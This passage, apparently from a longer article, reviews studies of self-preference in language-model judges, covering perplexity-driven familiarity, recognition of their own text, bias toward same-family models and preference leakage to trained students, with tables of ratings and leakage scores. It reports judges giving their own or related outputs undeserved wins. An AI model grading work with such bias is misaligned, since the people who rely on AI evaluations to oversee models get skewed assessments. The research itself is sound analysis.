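| | GPT-4: rated 2 | GPT-4: rated 5 | Experts: rated 2 | Experts: rated 5 |
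|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 | 5.34 | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Relevance | 7.53 | 5.51 | 7.14 | 6.26 |
| Factual consistency | 7.61 | 6.06 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
| Fluency | 7.45 | 6.01 | 7.71 | 6.39 |

Both GPT-4 and the experts gave higher ratings to more predictable (lower-perplexity) summaries. This could be reasonable, since garbled text is both unpredictable and bad. For fluency, GPT-4's ratings tracked perplexity about as closely as the experts' did. For coherence, however, perplexity differed by 2.8 between the summaries GPT-4 rated low and those it gave top ratings, compared with only 0.4 for the experts. Different use of the rating scale may explain part of that gap. If GPT-4 gave fewer top ratings, its top-rated summaries would be a more select group.

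The news articles being summarized provide better evidence of bias. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 for coherence came from articles with an average perplexity of 6.51, compared with 8.32 for those it rated 2. For the experts' ratings, the averages were almost the same (7.63 and 7.67). So only GPT-4's ratings depended on how predictable the article was.

Wataoka and colleagues tested whether familiarity, measured by perplexity, explains self-preference. Four of six open models responded to perplexity more strongly than Chatbot Arena voters did. For most of the models, an answer's chance of winning at a given perplexity was about the same whether or not the judge had written it. They conclude that the bias is essentially a response to perplexity rather than authorship.

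This argument has some gaps. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured self-preference. Human votes are noisy, which may partly explain why judges responded more strongly than people to predictable text. And one of the four models, from OpenAssistant, rewarded predictable text more than people did but slightly underrated its own answers, so familiarity can't be the only influence on how a judge treats its own text.

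### Recognizing its own text

Another explanation is that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then asked each model which summaries it had written and which were better. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those by people and the other models 73.5% of the time.

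The models also showed self-preference that quality couldn't explain. In an invented example, GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's 50% of the time. If the two judges agreed about quality, these rates would add up to 100%, not 120%. Panickssery and colleagues found a total above 100% for every pair of models.

Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. With 500 training articles, accuracy rose above 90%, and the better a model became at recognition, the more it preferred its own summaries. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, but they say the correlation doesn't prove it. The recognition and preference scores both average a model's confidence in its choices, and the training made the models more confident in general. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as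 comparing the lengths of summaries, showed the same relationship between the two scores.

Later results weaken this evidence. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiments with their control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more often than their own inferior ones. This result depends on GPT-5's judgments of which summaries were inferior.

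Pombal and colleagues compared the two explanations in nine open judges. They asked each judge whether it had written an answer and calculated the ratio separately for answers it recognized and answers it didn't. They also calculated the ratio for the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity:

| | Low perplexity only | Recognized as its own | Not recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
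| Medical advice | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Simple instructions | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

If familiarity were the whole explanation, the ratio should be 1 when the judge's own answers and other models' answers have similar perplexity. It was clearly above 1 for code and barely above 1 for medical advice. But the lowest quarter still covers a range of perplexities, and the judge's own answers may be the most predictable ones in it.

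The judges were much more lenient toward their own code when they recognized it. This fits the recognition explanation, but a judge may also be more likely to identify a program as its own if it considers the program correct.

Recognition and familiarity may also be partly the same thing. A model deciding whether it wrote a text has little evidence except how closely the text matches what it would have written. So familiarity might lead a judge both to recognize an answer as its own and to score it higher, without the recognition causing the higher score.

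Chae and colleagues tested for self-preference by having models judge story ingredients instead of prose. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 ingredients for a story from the same list of 200 one-sentence descriptions. They then rated their own and one another's selections without being told which model had made each one. The selections were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Seven judges gave their own selections higher average scores than they gave the other models' selections, but mostly because some models made better selections, which nearly every judge rated highly. Chae and colleagues found no self-preference in the overall score after they adjusted for selection quality and each judge's severity and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores.

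Self-preference may therefore depend on a model's wording, which is consistent with both explanations. Authorship may still matter when the judge is told about it. In Chae and colleagues' second experiment, selections labeled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 out of 7, and those labeled "another language model" averaged about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. By contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that revealing the models' identities reduced self-preference by about 8%. The difference may come from the labels, because a model's name also carries a reputation.

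These findings conflict less than they seem to. Most of what older measures counted as self-preference was probably ordinary error. The remaining self-preference is larger in capable models and has several plausible causes, including familiar wording and mistakes the judge repeats from its own answer. Telling a judge which output is its own can increase the bias, but there is weaker evidence that judges favor outputs they recognize without being told.

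### Preference for related models

If familiarity matters, judges should also favor text from closely related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this with four families of open models. No judge assessed its own answers. Each figure is the share of comparisons that a family's answers won, with ties counting as half:

| Answers from | Judge from the same family | Other judges | Difference (points) |
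|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

This comparison keeps the answers the same and changes the judge. Checking whether a judge gave its own family's answers more wins than other families' would mostly measure quality, since all the judges rated Qwen's answers best and Yi's worst. That method would have shown a bias of 16 points for Qwen and about zero for Yi.

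Awuni and colleagues also collected human verdicts on some of the pairs. Adjusting for which answer people preferred did not reduce the family effect. This suggests that people don't share the judges' preference, although the human verdicts were noisy.

Text from a judge's own model family was more familiar to it, with an average perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for text from other families. With other differences held constant, sharing a family with the judge raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. When familiarity was also held constant, the chance rose only to about 53%, and the regression coefficient for sharing a family was 61% smaller.

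Awuni and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean familiarity caused 61% of the effect. Something else, such as shared training data, could make related text both more predictable and more appealing. To test the cause directly, they propose varying how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality constant.

### Preference leakage

Models can be related through training data as well as through a shared developer. Developers often train a new model on a stronger model's answers, then use the stronger model to judge the new one. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, showed that such judges favor the models trained on their answers.

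They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against each other. For each student in a pair, the researchers calculated:

excess = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from the two teachers) / average win rate from the two teachers

The leakage score is the average of the two students' excesses. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, the score is 20%.

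The score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, 16.4% with Gemini and Llama, and about zero with GPT-4o and Llama. A larger student, Qwen2.5 14B, gave a similar pattern. The near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama shows that judges don't always favor their own students. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 write and judge so similarly that each rates the other's student as highly as its own.

The effect weakened as the link between the judge and the training data became more distant:

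| Source of the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative | 2.8% |

The second row is the clearest case of inheritance between models. The judge wrote none of the new student's training data, but the features it rewards still reached the student through an intermediate model.

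The judges identified their students' answers with 30% to 53% accuracy, no better than guessing overall. A small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82% of the time, so the answers contained recognizable traces of the teachers. The judges apparently favored these traces without being able to identify their source, which is evidence against explicit recognition as the cause of the preference.

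Li and colleagues then had another model rewrite the answers to remove features of style, format or wording. Removing style lowered the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing format lowered it to 9.8%. Some of this reduction may have occurred because one model rewrote all the answers, making them more alike. Even the rewrite aimed only at wording lowered the score to 11.2%.

Human judgments suggest that the extra wins are often undeserved. Li and colleagues collected human-labeled pairs of answers, one of them from a student of GPT-4 such as the chatbot Vicuna. GPT-4's error rate was 17.8 points higher when people preferred the other model's answer than when they preferred its student's. As with Wataoka and colleagues' measure, careless human votes would make GPT-4 look biased if the students' answers were usually better.

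The score was 23.6% when the student copied the teacher's answers, but only 5.2% when the student first learned from human-written answers and then from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers. The teacher therefore passed on much less of what it rewards through its preference labels than through its own writing. Li and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison with human teachers, so it remains unclear whether people also influence models less by choosing answers than by writing them.
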